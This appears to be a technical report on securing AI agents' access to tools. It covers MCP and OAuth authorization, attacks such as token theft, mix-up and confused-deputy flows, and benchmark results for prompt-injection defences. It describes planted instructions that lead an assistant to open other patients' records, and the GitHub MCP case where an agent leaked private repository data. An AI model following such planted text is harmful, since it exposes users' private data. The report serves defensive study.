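2. When it requests a token, it proves to the authorization server that it has the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token, in a claim called `cnf`.
3. For each request to the records service, the harness signs a short proof. This contains the type of request, the service's address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
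4. The records service verifies the token as before. It then verifies the proof and checks that the key matches the fingerprint in `cnf`.

The thief has the token but can't sign a new proof. An old proof copied from the same log is of little use, because the service accepts only recent ones and can refuse an identifier it has already received. However, the proof covers the main part of the address but not the query string or the request body. If the record number is in one of those parts and the service doesn't store identifiers, a thief who quickly intercepts a proof for p-17 might be able to use it for p-18.

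Mutual TLS, which RFC 8705 applies to OAuth, uses the encrypted connection instead. Normally only the server presents a certificate when a connection opens. Here the harness presents one too, and the token contains a fingerprint of it. The records service compares this fingerprint with the certificate on the connection. The harness doesn't have to sign a proof for each request, but the method is awkward with a gateway because the gateway opens its own connection to the records service, using its own certificate. The clinic must either have the gateway pass on the harness's certificate in a way the service can trust or issue the gateway its own token.

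Both methods depend on the service looking at `cnf`. A service that has never heard of this claim will ignore it and accept the stolen token like any other. They also don't replace the audience check, as these cases show for the records service:

| What happens | Audience check | Key check |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar service presents the token it received | Refuse | Refuse |
| A thief presents a stolen token for the records service | Pass | Refuse |
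| The harness sends its calendar token by mistake | Refuse | Pass |
| A planted letter leads the assistant to request p-18 | Pass | Pass |

In the last case the harness has the right token and key and signs the proof itself, so someone who takes over the harness can do the same. A private key in a file beside the token is as easy to steal as the token, so the clinic should keep it in a separate program or a security chip that signs proofs but never releases the key. An intruder could still request signatures while inside the harness, but couldn't keep signing proofs from another computer after the clinic had shut them out.

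## How does the Model Context Protocol apply these rules?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents and tools a common format for their requests and results. A developer who wants five agents to use twenty tools would otherwise have to write up to a hundred separate connections. The protocol also has rules for access tokens. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), each participant takes a role from OAuth:

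| Part of the clinic's system | Role in MCP | Role in OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Client | Client, which requests and presents tokens |
| Tool server, with `read_record` and `create_appointment` | Server | Resource server, which accepts tokens |
| Authorization server | Authorization server | Authorization server, which issues tokens |

The records service isn't in the table because the harness reaches it only through the tool server.

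These rules belong to the revision of 28 July 2026. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells login software, describes that revision as current in September. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, MCP began as a way for one application to talk to a program on the same computer. Rules for servers on the internet came later, in stages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, trace the earlier stages, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) covers the latest:

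| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authentication requirements for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth for connections over the web |
| 18 June 2025 | Metadata that names the authorization server, tokens for a named server, and a required audience check |
| 25 November 2025 | A new preferred way for clients to identify themselves |
| 28 July 2026 | A required issuer check by the client, and no more protocol sessions |

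### From refusal to token

Suppose the harness connects to the clinic's tool server, `https://tools.clinic.example`, for the first time.

1. **Refusal.** The harness sends a request without a token. The tool server refuses it with status code 401 and returns the address of a metadata document. It should also name the scope the request needs, here `records:read`.
2. **Discovery.** The harness downloads the document, whose format RFC 9728 defines, and finds the clinic's authorization server in it. It then downloads that server's own metadata and records the issuer name.
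3. **Identification.** The harness gives the authorization server a client ID. In the preferred method, this is a web address where the authorization server can read the harness's name and the return addresses it uses.
4. **Request.** The harness opens Rao's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the scope, a fingerprint of a fresh secret and a `resource` parameter with the tool server's address, as RFC 8707 defines.
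5. **Approval.** Rao logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with an authorization code and, in a parameter called `iss`, its own name.
6. **Issuer check.** The harness compares `iss` with the name it recorded in step 2 and stops if they differ.
7. **Token.** The harness sends the code, the secret and the same `resource` value to the authorization server, which returns an access token.
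8. **Use.** The harness attaches the token to every request. The tool server verifies it and checks that the audience is the tool server itself.

The secret in steps 4 and 7 is part of a method called PKCE. Someone who copies the code from Rao's browser can't trade it for a token without the secret. A client must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata doesn't show support for PKCE.

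The harness must send the `resource` parameter even to an authorization server that ignores it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the parameter ties a token to its audience only if the authorization server supports this. An older server may issue a token without the right audience. The tool server must refuse such a token unless it can confirm in some other way that the token is meant for it. A developer may be tempted to delete this check to get the connection working. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes audience mismatches among the faults it found in public projects. In one project, a mismatched claim stopped the server from handling requests at all.

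The `resource` value should be as specific as possible. If the clinic runs its records and calendar tools as two servers on one machine, the values `https://tools.clinic.example/records` and `https://tools.clinic.example/calendar` give each server its own audience, whereas `https://tools.clinic.example` would give both the same one.

Discovery also carries a risk, because in step 2 the harness downloads from addresses that the tool server supplied. A malicious tool server could supply an address inside the clinic's network, or the address where cloud machines get their credentials, and try to learn what is stored there from the harness's error messages. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to refuse private addresses, including those reached through redirects.

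### Two values called `iss`

The issuer check in step 6 prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose Rao's assistant also uses an outside dictation tool with its own authorization server, and an attacker has taken over that server. The attack works like this:

1. The harness opens Rao's browser at the attacker's server, which forwards the browser to the clinic's authorization server with a request for access to the clinic's tools.
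2. Rao sees the clinic's usual login page and approves.
3. The clinic's server sends the harness a genuine code.
4. The harness started this login with the dictation company, so it sends the code to the attacker's server, along with the PKCE secret.
5. The attacker trades both for a token that works at the clinic's tool server.

If the clinic's server includes `iss` in its reply, the harness finds the clinic's name where it expected the dictation company's and stops before it sends the code. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the harness itself hands over the secret. The `resource` parameter doesn't either, because the attacker can change it in the first step.

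The client must compare the two names character by character, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a difference. If `iss` is missing, the client rejects the reply only if the metadata from step 2 indicated that the server would send it. The check therefore doesn't protect a clinic whose own authorization server never sends `iss`. The protocol currently only recommends sending it, but the maintainers expect to require it in a future revision.

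This parameter is easy to confuse with the `iss` claim in a JWT, especially since both normally contain the same name:

| | `iss` parameter | `iss` claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the address that returns the browser to the harness | Inside the signed access token |
| Who checks it | The harness | The tool server |
| When | Once, before trading the code for a token | On every request |
| What the check prevents | Sending a code to the wrong authorization server | Accepting a token from an unknown issuer |

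A harness that checks the parameter does nothing to protect a tool server that skips the claim.

### Why the tool server must not forward the token

To answer a call to `read_record`, the tool server has to request p-17 from the records service. The protocol forbids the server from forwarding the token it already holds for Rao, although that would be the simplest solution.

The token's audience is the tool server, so a correctly written records service would reject it anyway. Forwarding works only if the records service doesn't check the audience or if both services have the same audience. In either case, anyone with a token for the tool server can also call the records service directly and bypass the tool server's limits, such as a maximum number of records per minute. It's also hard to tell from the records service's logs which requests came through the tool server.

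A tool server can also make the reverse mistake by accepting a token issued for the records service and passing it on. Someone who stole such a token could then send requests through the tool server, and the records service might accept them because they came from a familiar machine.

The tool server should instead act as a client of the records service and present a separate token issued by the authorization server that the records service trusts. Token exchange can produce one that names both Rao and the assistant. But the ban on forwarding doesn't specify whose permissions the new token carries. A tool server that used its own account for every doctor would comply with the ban and still be a confused deputy. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in detail, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf, so this question comes up often.

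A server in this position can also become a confused deputy during login. For example, the tool server might connect to an outside laboratory that identifies it by the same client ID no matter which harness is using it.

1. Rao approves the connection on the laboratory's page. The laboratory leaves a cookie in Rao's browser that records the approval for this client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the tool server, gives a malicious website as its return address, and sends Rao a link.
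3. Rao clicks the link. The laboratory finds the cookie, skips its approval page and sends a code to the tool server.
4. The tool server issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's website.
5. The attacker trades this code for a token and uses the laboratory's data as Rao.

Rao approved a different client. To prevent the attack, the tool server must show its own approval page for each new client before it sends the browser to the laboratory. The page must name the client, the scopes and the return address.

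### Asking for more scopes

An assistant may need another scope partway through a task. Suppose Rao's token has only `records:read` and the assistant calls `create_appointment`. The tool server should refuse with status code 403 and name the missing scope, `appointments:create`. The harness then requests a new token and retries the call.

If *S* is the set of scopes the client has requested before and *C* is the set in the refusal, the client should now request

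*S* ∪ *C*.

This rule avoids repeated token requests. If the harness requested only *C*, the new token would let it create appointments but no longer read records. An assistant that read a record and booked an appointment for each of ten patients could need twenty tokens, perhaps with a prompt for Rao each time. With the rule, the server also doesn't have to keep track of which scopes a client already has.

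But with this rule the set never shrinks. If Rao has the assistant correct one note at two o'clock, the harness adds `records:write`, and each later token includes it. When Rao asks for only a summary at four o'clock, a planted letter could lead the assistant to change any record that Rao may write to. A short token lifetime doesn't help, because the harness requests the whole set again.

Combining scopes is recommended but not required, so a harness can reasonably combine them within one task and return to the initial scopes for the next. The authorization server may also grant fewer scopes than the harness requests. The model's own calls trigger these requests, so if the server approves them automatically, a hijacked assistant can get any scope by calling a tool that needs it. If Rao must approve each request, the result depends on how carefully Rao reads the prompts.

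The client's first request for scopes can already be too broad. If the tool server refuses a call without naming a scope, the client should ask for every scope in the server's published list. The maintainers intend that list to contain only the minimum for basic use, but they also describe an attack that starts when a server has published all its scopes and a client requests them all. The clinic can avoid this by naming a scope in every refusal. The maintainers recommend that servers also include related scopes that clients often need together, so that users get fewer prompts. For a clinic, listing only the scopes that the refused call needs seems better.

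### Requests without sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP server could give each connection a session ID, which the client sent in a header. The new revision removes these sessions. A server that needs to keep data between calls now creates a handle, a short identifier for the stored work, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.

Suppose the clinic's tool server saves unfinished summaries. Rao's assistant starts a summary of p-17 and receives the handle `draft-204`. Dr Lind's assistant gets `draft-205` for a summary of p-19. If a planted letter contains an instruction to open `draft-205` and Rao's assistant follows it, a server that doesn't check access to drafts will return text from a record that Rao isn't allowed to read.

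The handle is part of what the model writes, like the `user_id` in the faulty version of `read_record`, so it can't prove who is asking. The server has to take the user from the token:

```
# Wrong: anyone with the handle gets the draft
draft = drafts[args.draft_id]

# Right: the handle works only for the user in the token
claims = verify(token)
draft  = drafts[(claims.iss, claims.sub, args.draft_id)]
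         or refuse
```

Long random handles that expire are harder to guess, but they don't replace this check, because a handle passes through the model's text and may end up in a log or an email. The server should also look up p-17's access control list again before it returns the draft, in case the clinic has withdrawn Rao's access since the assistant wrote the draft.

The revision also requires requests over the web to include the method and the tool's name in headers. A gateway may therefore no longer need to open the body, as Alibaba's does, to distinguish `read_record` from `delete_record`. It can safely rely on the headers only if the tool server rejects any request whose headers and body don't match, and the revision defines an error for this case.

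Servers must also state how long a client may keep certain results, including data it has read, and whether shared programs such as gateways may store them. If the clinic marked p-17 as `public` by mistake, a gateway could send its stored copy to the next user without contacting the tool server.

### What the protocol leaves open

Authorization was optional in the June 2025 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and remains optional in the July 2026 revision. A server with no authentication can therefore comply fully with the protocol.

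Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through standard input and output, the text channels between two local programs, shouldn't use the OAuth procedure. They take their credentials from their environment, usually from variables that the user or harness has set. This is reasonable for a program that only the harness can reach, but it doesn't make the credentials expire, and an agent with a command line may be able to read them.

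The protocol also has no standard way for a scope to name a single record. Its example scopes are `files:read` and `files:write`. When a server refuses a call, it may choose which scopes to list based on the call's arguments, so the clinic could define a scope such as `records:read:p-17`. The harness would then add one scope for each patient, and by the end of the day the token would cover everyone Rao had seen. The clinic still needs its access control lists, because the maintainers list relying on a token's scopes, without any authorization logic in the server, as a common mistake.

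### How many servers check their callers

Three often-cited figures on MCP servers seem to contradict one another. They come from Zhou and colleagues, from Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, and from Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*:

| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers, found with two search engines for internet-connected devices | 40.55% no authentication, 29.00% fixed tokens or keys, 30.45% OAuth |
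| Padilla | 414 live servers from eleven sources, July 2026 | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Skverer | Descriptions of 5,205 code projects, October 2025 | 8.5% OAuth |

Zhou and colleagues have the largest sample of live servers. They sent each candidate an opening MCP message and kept those that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers. An open server isn't always dangerous. Most of those they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database that anyone could query, with more than 5,000 records of names, addresses and phone numbers.

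Padilla's 91.8% is probably too high for public servers in general, because his tests excluded servers that returned an authentication error. A server without OAuth also isn't necessarily open, since it may use a fixed key. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. Three days later, 193 of the 464 had disappeared, so any such percentage describes a population that changes within days. Padilla works alone, and nobody has yet repeated the scans.

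A server that uses OAuth can still be insecure. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested, and 325 in total. On 114 servers, anyone could anonymously register a client with any return address. An attacker could then send a user a genuine login link and receive the resulting authorization code. On 81, the authorization server accepted requests with PKCE missing or weakened. The researchers confirmed each flaw by hand, which matters because *Rethinking MCP Security* reports that fewer than half of a sample of automated scanner alerts about MCP servers were correct.

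The researchers tested only servers that let clients register automatically, because they couldn't test others at scale, so the 119 servers aren't a random sample. Automatic registration is also the feature with the most flaws. The July revision discourages it but keeps it for compatibility, and the protocol's maintainers promise to wait at least twelve months before removing a discouraged feature.

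There is much less evidence about audience checks. Zhou and colleagues looked for nine kinds of flaw, none of which involves these checks. To test whether a server checks the audience, a researcher needs a genuine token that the server's own issuer made for a different service. Such tokens are hard to get for thousands of servers run by strangers.

Protocol versions give indirect evidence of how many servers check a token's audience. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) found 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026, of which 219 (1.7%) reported a revision from June 2025 or later, when the audience check became a requirement. The share that performs the check may be higher. Under those revisions, a server normally replies with the version the client requested if it supports that version, so the figure may partly reflect what Censys's scanner requested. Some servers may also check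 the audience without being required to.

### Where the 8.5% comes from

The 8.5% figure for OAuth use comes from Skverer's report of 15 October 2025 for Astrix, which sells security for programs' credentials. Skverer collected the README files, or introductory descriptions, of 5,205 GitHub projects and had a language model classify the credentials they mentioned. About 53% mentioned fixed keys or tokens, 8.5% OAuth, and 26.4% credentials that the model couldn't classify. OAuth's share is about 14% among projects with an identifiable type. The number of servers may also be smaller than the headline figure, because Skverer reports that about 30% of the downloaded projects weren't real MCP servers.

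Servers use most of these credentials, such as GitHub keys, to reach other services. A README that mentions such a key doesn't show how the server authenticates its own callers, and Skverer didn't contact any running servers.

Dumbris (2026), in *Only 8.5% of MCP Servers Use OAuth*, repeated the number in March 2026 without this context and described the sample as servers from public registries, community repositories and company deployments. The 30.45% from Zhou and colleagues is the better figure for the share of public servers that request OAuth from their callers, because they tested live servers for this.

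## How well do these controls work in tests, and what do they cost?

Researchers measure how much harm a control prevents by giving agents a set of tasks, planting malicious instructions in the material the agents read, and comparing the results with and without the control. Counting the servers that use OAuth shows only how widely developers have adopted that control.

A good test reports the share of attacks stopped, how many legitimate tasks the agent completes, how often the control refuses a call the task needs, how much delay it adds, and how much work its policies take to write. The share of attacks stopped isn't enough by itself, because if the clinic's records service refused every request, no attack would succeed but Rao's assistant would be useless. Surapani and colleagues add that a control should fit an organisation's existing identity systems and preserve its audit records.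 They note that the field has no agreed criteria for any of this.

### AgentDojo and its limits

Many results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with email and a calendar. After each run, one program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it followed the planted instructions.

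In one of the 97 user tasks in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent, so the agent has to raise scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. The notice can also contain a planted instruction to redirect scheduled payment 6 to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a control that checks only tool names has to allow both or refuse both.

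They also found that five of the 16 banking tasks count as completed if the agent does nothing, so a control that blocks everything gets credit for them. More seriously, both scores cover only what the agent did. If the model doesn't follow the planted text, the attack fails even if the control would have allowed it, so the control looks more effective than it is.

A control's score also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) divides AgentDojo's attacks into 524 that need a tool the user's task doesn't use and 85 that only change an argument of a tool the task already uses. A control that never checks arguments can therefore still score well. AgentDojo may also have become too easy, since three of the defences they tested stopped every attack on all four models.

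### How the systems choose permissions

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model receives each request with the list of tools and writes a policy, which is a set of rules about tool names and arguments. For Rao, a rule might allow `read_record` only with the argument `p-17`. A program refuses any call that no rule allows.

As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

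*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

If the new policy allows only what the old one did, Progent applies it automatically. If it allows anything more, Progent requests approval. If a planted letter caused the model to add p-19 to the policy, the solver would detect the expansion.

In ToolFence, a model also writes the permissions, but each permission specifies where sensitive values must come from. If Rao asks the assistant to pay the invoice in a certain file, the recipient must come from that file, and the permission covers one payment. The model that writes the permissions never reads outside material. When the agent makes a call that no permission covers, a second model reviews the call and may add a permission.

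Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test whether a task needs a tool by running the task in a sandbox with and without it. They define the tool's necessity as the difference in the probability of success. In one task, an agent searched the logs for a failed software release and filed a bug report. It normally succeeded 93% of the time, but only 5% without the tool for reading files. Removing the command line made no clear difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs, so a policy based on past use would have kept it. PRISM groups tasks into a few roles, gives each role a small set of tools, and picks a role for a new task from its description.

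MiniScope, by Zhu and colleagues, chooses among OAuth scopes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it ranks scopes by which ones contain others, then makes the remaining choices using an optimiser with assigned costs. If both `records:read` and a broader `records:all` would allow a task, the ranking favours the narrower one. If the agent could notify a patient with either `email:send` or `sms:send`, neither scope contains the other, so the choice depends on the costs, which somebody has to set sensibly. Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique, so two choices with the same cost might give the agent quite different powers.

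In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) instead hide risky tools from the agent until it needs them and a trusted step has authorised their use. They call this risk-aware causal gating (RACG). Under RACG, the clinic's assistant wouldn't have `send_email` until someone had confirmed the recipient.

### What the tests found

These are the main results, in percent. In each pair, the first figure is without the control and the second is with it.

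| System | Test and agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9 → 1.0 | Little change |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3 → 3.9 | Little change |
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2 → 0.0 | 66.3 → 64.3 |
| ToolFence | ASB, Qwen3-max | 40.2 → 4.2 | 71.5 → 67.2 |
| ToolFence | MCPTox, Qwen3-max | 38.1 → 6.1 | 67.2 → 65.4 |
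| ToolFence | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 76.3 → 29.4 | 62.4 → 61.1 |
| PRISM | AgentDojo's planted instructions, four models | 58.2 → 6.1 | 79.4 → 78.2 (three benchmarks) |
| RACG | RiskGate, scripted agent | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |

The Agent Security Bench (ASB) covers ten kinds of agent, and ToolFence's version of it includes false entries in an agent's memory. MCPTox puts the planted text in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps.

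The rows can't be used to rank the systems. Even on AgentDojo, the attack success rate without any control ranges from 21.2% to 58.2%, because the studies used different models and attacks. PRISM's figure also counts every case in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action, whether or not the attacker's goal was achieved.

Shi and colleagues ran their main Progent tests with every expansion of permissions approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee that permissions can't grow without review therefore gave no protection in those runs, and the 1.0% attack success rate mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. With no updates to the initial policy, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded, and with a person reviewing the policies, none did. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's work might be manageable.

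Shi and colleagues also helped Progent complete its tasks on AgentDojo by allowing all non-sensitive, read-only tools in advance. A clinic couldn't treat `read_record` this way, because opening the wrong patient's record is one of the main harms it wants to prevent.

ToolFence's tests used the same attacks against every defence, so the results can be compared fairly. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence, AttriGuard and CaMeL all stopped every attack. Without an attack, the agent completed 64.3% of its tasks under ToolFence, 61.2% under AttriGuard and 43.1% under CaMeL. CaMeL has a trusted model plan the task as a program and tracks where every value came from, a strict approach that makes many ordinary tasks fail.

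CaMeL was also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the mean time for a task rose from 6.3 seconds to 81.7 with CaMeL and to 10.3 with ToolFence. Most of this delay comes from extra calls to language models. Coded checks add very little, and took microseconds in AgentCap. In a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, having a model judge every call took 3.6 times as long as no defence and let 7.0% of attacks through, while ToolFence took 1.8 times as long as no defence and let 5.1% through. For most calls, then, checking permissions written in advance with code seems faster than having a model judge the call, and at least as safe.

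### What PRISM means by reachable damage

Luo and colleagues report that PRISM reduces the "blast radius" from 100% to 15.9% of tools. This percentage doesn't measure how much harm the tools could do.

They draw a graph of the tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the first one's output can serve as the second one's input, or if the agent actually passed a value between them in earlier runs. Let *H* be the set of all high-risk tools, *m* the set of tools the agent has, and *e* the tool where the attacker gets in. If Reach(*e*, *m*) is the set of tools the attacker can get to from *e* by following the arrows, the blast radius is

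|Reach(*e*, *m*) ∩ *H*| / |*H*|.

PRISM searches for the set of tools that keeps this number low for the worst choice of *e* and still lets the agent do its work.

Suppose the clinic has five high-risk tools, for writing and deleting records, creating and cancelling appointments, and sending email. For Rao's request, the assistant has only `read_record` and `create_appointment`. If it reads a planted letter through `read_record`, the attacker can reach `create_appointment`, because the record contains the patient number that a booking needs. That is one of the five high-risk tools, so the blast radius is 20%. Adding `send_email` could raise it to 40%.

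For AgentDojo and one of the other two benchmarks, Luo and colleagues counted tools that write, send or execute as high-risk, but not tools that only read. By that definition, the assistant's blast radius would be the same whether `read_record` could open p-17 alone or all 50,000 records. The measure is useful for deciding which tools to grant, but it does not measure the effect of access control lists on single records.

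The experiments also take work to set up, because a clinic would first have to build a realistic copy of its systems with invented patients. PRISM needed 512 sandbox runs for each benchmark, but these take only about 3.6 hours if run one after another.

### Why RACG's perfect score proves little

The scripted agent in Iyer and Babu's test follows any planted instruction if it has the tool the instruction calls for. Every attack succeeded when all 100 tools were visible, compared with 25% under a simpler filter that showed only the next tool on the shortest route to the goal, and none under RACG. Attacks on seven hosted models, from Claude Opus 4 to Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, succeeded at the same 25% and 0% rates under the two filters.

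These figures follow almost directly from how the researchers built the test. A quarter of the 80 stress tasks contained a dangerous shortcut, and an agent can't call a tool it doesn't have. Whether the condition for showing the tool can be trusted matters more. Iyer and Babu confirm that the protection fails if planted text can set the authorisation, for example by marking a recipient as confirmed. RACG also doesn't check the tool's arguments once the agent has access to it. It increased token use modestly, by about 17%. Tokens are the small units in which models read and write text.

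### Reliable code, unreliable policies

A program can apply a policy correctly and still allow the wrong call. Sharma and colleagues tested for this by checking whether five defences would allow calls that the agent might never make. For the rent task, they checked whether the agent would be allowed to change payment 7 to the correct value of 1,200, and then to three wrong values.

AC4A allowed all four changes when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policy, but refused all four, including the correct one, when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it. The same code enforced both policies. Progent allowed all four with either model, and CaMeL refused all four with either. Permission Assistant, which has a model judge each call, gave the right answer every time. This is only one task, but it shows how a policy can be too broad or too narrow even when the code that enforces it works correctly.

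Across all 97 tasks, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 test calls, most of them unnecessary for the task. They give each unnecessary call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects other people or money. A defence's leakage is

(total weight of the unnecessary calls it allows) / (total weight of all unnecessary calls).

If a test offers one harmless read with weight 1 and one payment to a stranger with weight 27, a defence that allows only the read has a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%, while one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/28, or about 96%. A second score measures the share of necessary calls that the defence allows, so a defence that refuses everything scores zero on it. A clinic would need different weights, because the scale gives ordinary reads a low weight, but nobody can undo the disclosure of a patient's record.

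Leakage differed by less than one percentage point between two of the defences, but their task completion rates differed by 37 points. A clinic therefore can't infer from a low completion rate that a defence is strict. The measurements are uncertain because AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and leakage changed somewhat when the researchers repeated the questions. Sharma also co-wrote AC4A, so the study is a more independent test of the other four defences.

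ToolFence's tests show what happens when permissions are too tight or too loose. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed the second model, so that missing permissions could no longer be added, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% with no defence. The first model had evidently left out many permissions that the tasks needed. When they instead removed the rules about argument values, the rate of successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

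In long attacks, the second model also sometimes approved permissions that were too broad because the malicious step looked like a normal part of the work. The user's request can cause errors too. Li, Cao and Xiao found that ToolFence treated an attacker's account number as trusted in one banking task because the request gave it as a new landlord's.

PRISM sometimes mispredicts which tools a task needs. Its predictions were right 88.7% of the time when it had removed only one or two tools, but 81.4% when it had left only a few, as it does in use. It also chose the wrong role for about 5% of tasks. When its confidence is low, PRISM grants only the tools that the two most likely roles share and prompts the user about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions and would probably happen more often with new kinds of task.

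In RACG, setting the risk penalty too low can block legitimate work. The planner scores each step, adds a penalty for risk, and picks the route with the lowest total. A high-risk step scores 1 + 4λ, where the administrator sets λ. At λ = 0.5 the step scores 3, so the planner picks it over a safe route with four steps. The authorisation check then blocks the step, and the task fails. Half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed this way. At λ = 2 the step scores 9, so the planner takes the safe route, and none of these tasks failed.

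Revising a policy can also break a task, even when the new policy is more generous, as Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) describe in *Agenra*. Suppose the clinic's assistant may cancel appointment B once and appointment A once, and the program searches these permissions in that order. An administrator then extends the first permission to cover either appointment. If the assistant cancels A first, it uses up the first permission, and the second doesn't cover B. The new policy would also let it cancel A twice. Checking each request separately wouldn't reveal either problem, so Agenra compares the old and new policies over whole sequences of calls. In a test of 51 revisions written by the researchers, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence working and none of the 30 that broke one. But the researchers point out that a revision can keep all legitimate work possible and still permit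 something harmful, such as sending a report twice.

### Tests by other researchers and attacks that adapt

Most of these results come from the systems' own designers. The closest to an independent replication of Progent's test is in the PRISM study, where the agent carried out a high-risk action in 20.5% of AgentDojo's injection cases. Progent's designers reported a 1.0% attack success rate. However, Luo and colleagues wrote one policy template for each class of task, whereas Progent normally has a model write a policy for each request. They also used different models and a broader definition of failure. Their result doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that Progent's protection depends heavily on who writes the policies and how closely they fit each task.

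CaMeL's results also vary. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 23 percentage points in the ToolFence study, which used AgentDojo, but by only about 2 points in the PRISM study, which used three benchmarks and different models. In both studies, the researchers compared CaMeL with their own system.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious text in a tool's result could cause a policy update to loosen them. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone refuses updates that wrongly expand permissions. There is some reason to doubt that people would, since Claude Code's users accept the vast majority of permission prompts.

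The planted instructions in these tests are usually fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the defence's refusals and try something else. AgentLAB comes closer to a real attack because its designers refined each attack over many rounds before fixing it, though they didn't refine them against ToolFence in particular. ToolFence did far worse there than on AgentDojo, with 29.4% of attacks succeeding against Qwen3-max and 38.3% against Llama 3.3 70B. Shi and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that relied on users approving the wrong expansions, and report that Progent still stopped a substantial share of attempts. ScopeGate withstood a model that adapted to its refusals, though only in Mellafe Zuvic's own small test.

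None of these studies measured attacks on a system in everyday use. Alibaba's gateway has run in production for months, but its published results are mainly about speed. Luo and colleagues warn that simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, so a policy that works in simulation may block more legitimate work in practice. To measure this before relying on such a policy, a clinic could run it for a few weeks without enforcing it and have staff review each call it would have refused.

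## What harm can an agent still do within its permissions?

Suppose every control at the clinic works. The token is genuine and a few minutes old, and the records service checks the access control list on each request. Rao's assistant may read p-17 and create one appointment. It can still leave an allergy out of the summary, book the follow-up for the wrong week, or paste the diagnosis into the calendar invitation, where the billing clerk will see it. Both services will accept these requests because access control checks only whether a principal may perform an action, not whether the action is wise or whether Rao wanted it.

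Permissions cannot prevent a bad summary. Rao has to check it, which is easier if the assistant links each statement to the entry it came from. Other harms come from how permitted actions combine or when they take effect, and a program can track both.

### Permitted reading plus permitted sending

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a data leak in which every request was permitted. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public code repository and several private ones, then connected it to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions for an agent. When the account's owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read theirs, fetched data from the private repositories, including the owner's salary and a plan to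 move to South America, and published it in a proposed change to the public repository.

The agent in the demonstration could reach the private data because it worked on the user's account. The demonstration didn't use a bug in GitHub's server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. Intersecting the agent's permissions with the owner's wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the owner may read the private repositories and write to the public one. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

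Invariant Labs proposes a rule that allows one repository per session. A program between the agent and the server compares the repository in each call with the one in earlier calls, and refuses the call if they differ. Under this rule, the agent could have read the public issues but could not have opened a private repository afterwards. The rule works even if nobody recognises the planted text as an attack. At the clinic, a similar rule would allow one patient per session.

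However, it covers only the calls its author listed, so an agent that also had an email tool could still send out a private repository's contents. It would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as copying a fix from one to the other. And it wouldn't keep the diagnosis out of the calendar invitation, because that leak involves only one patient.

### Information-flow rules

A more general remedy is to label data and control where it may go. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains such a system. Each agent and each resource has a set of secrecy labels, which record where data came from, and a set of integrity labels, which record how trustworthy it is. Let *S*ₐ and *I*ₐ be the agent's two sets, and *S*ᵣ and *I*ᵣ the resource's. The rules are:

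- The agent may read if *S*ᵣ ⊆ *S*ₐ and *I*ᵣ ⊇ *I*ₐ.
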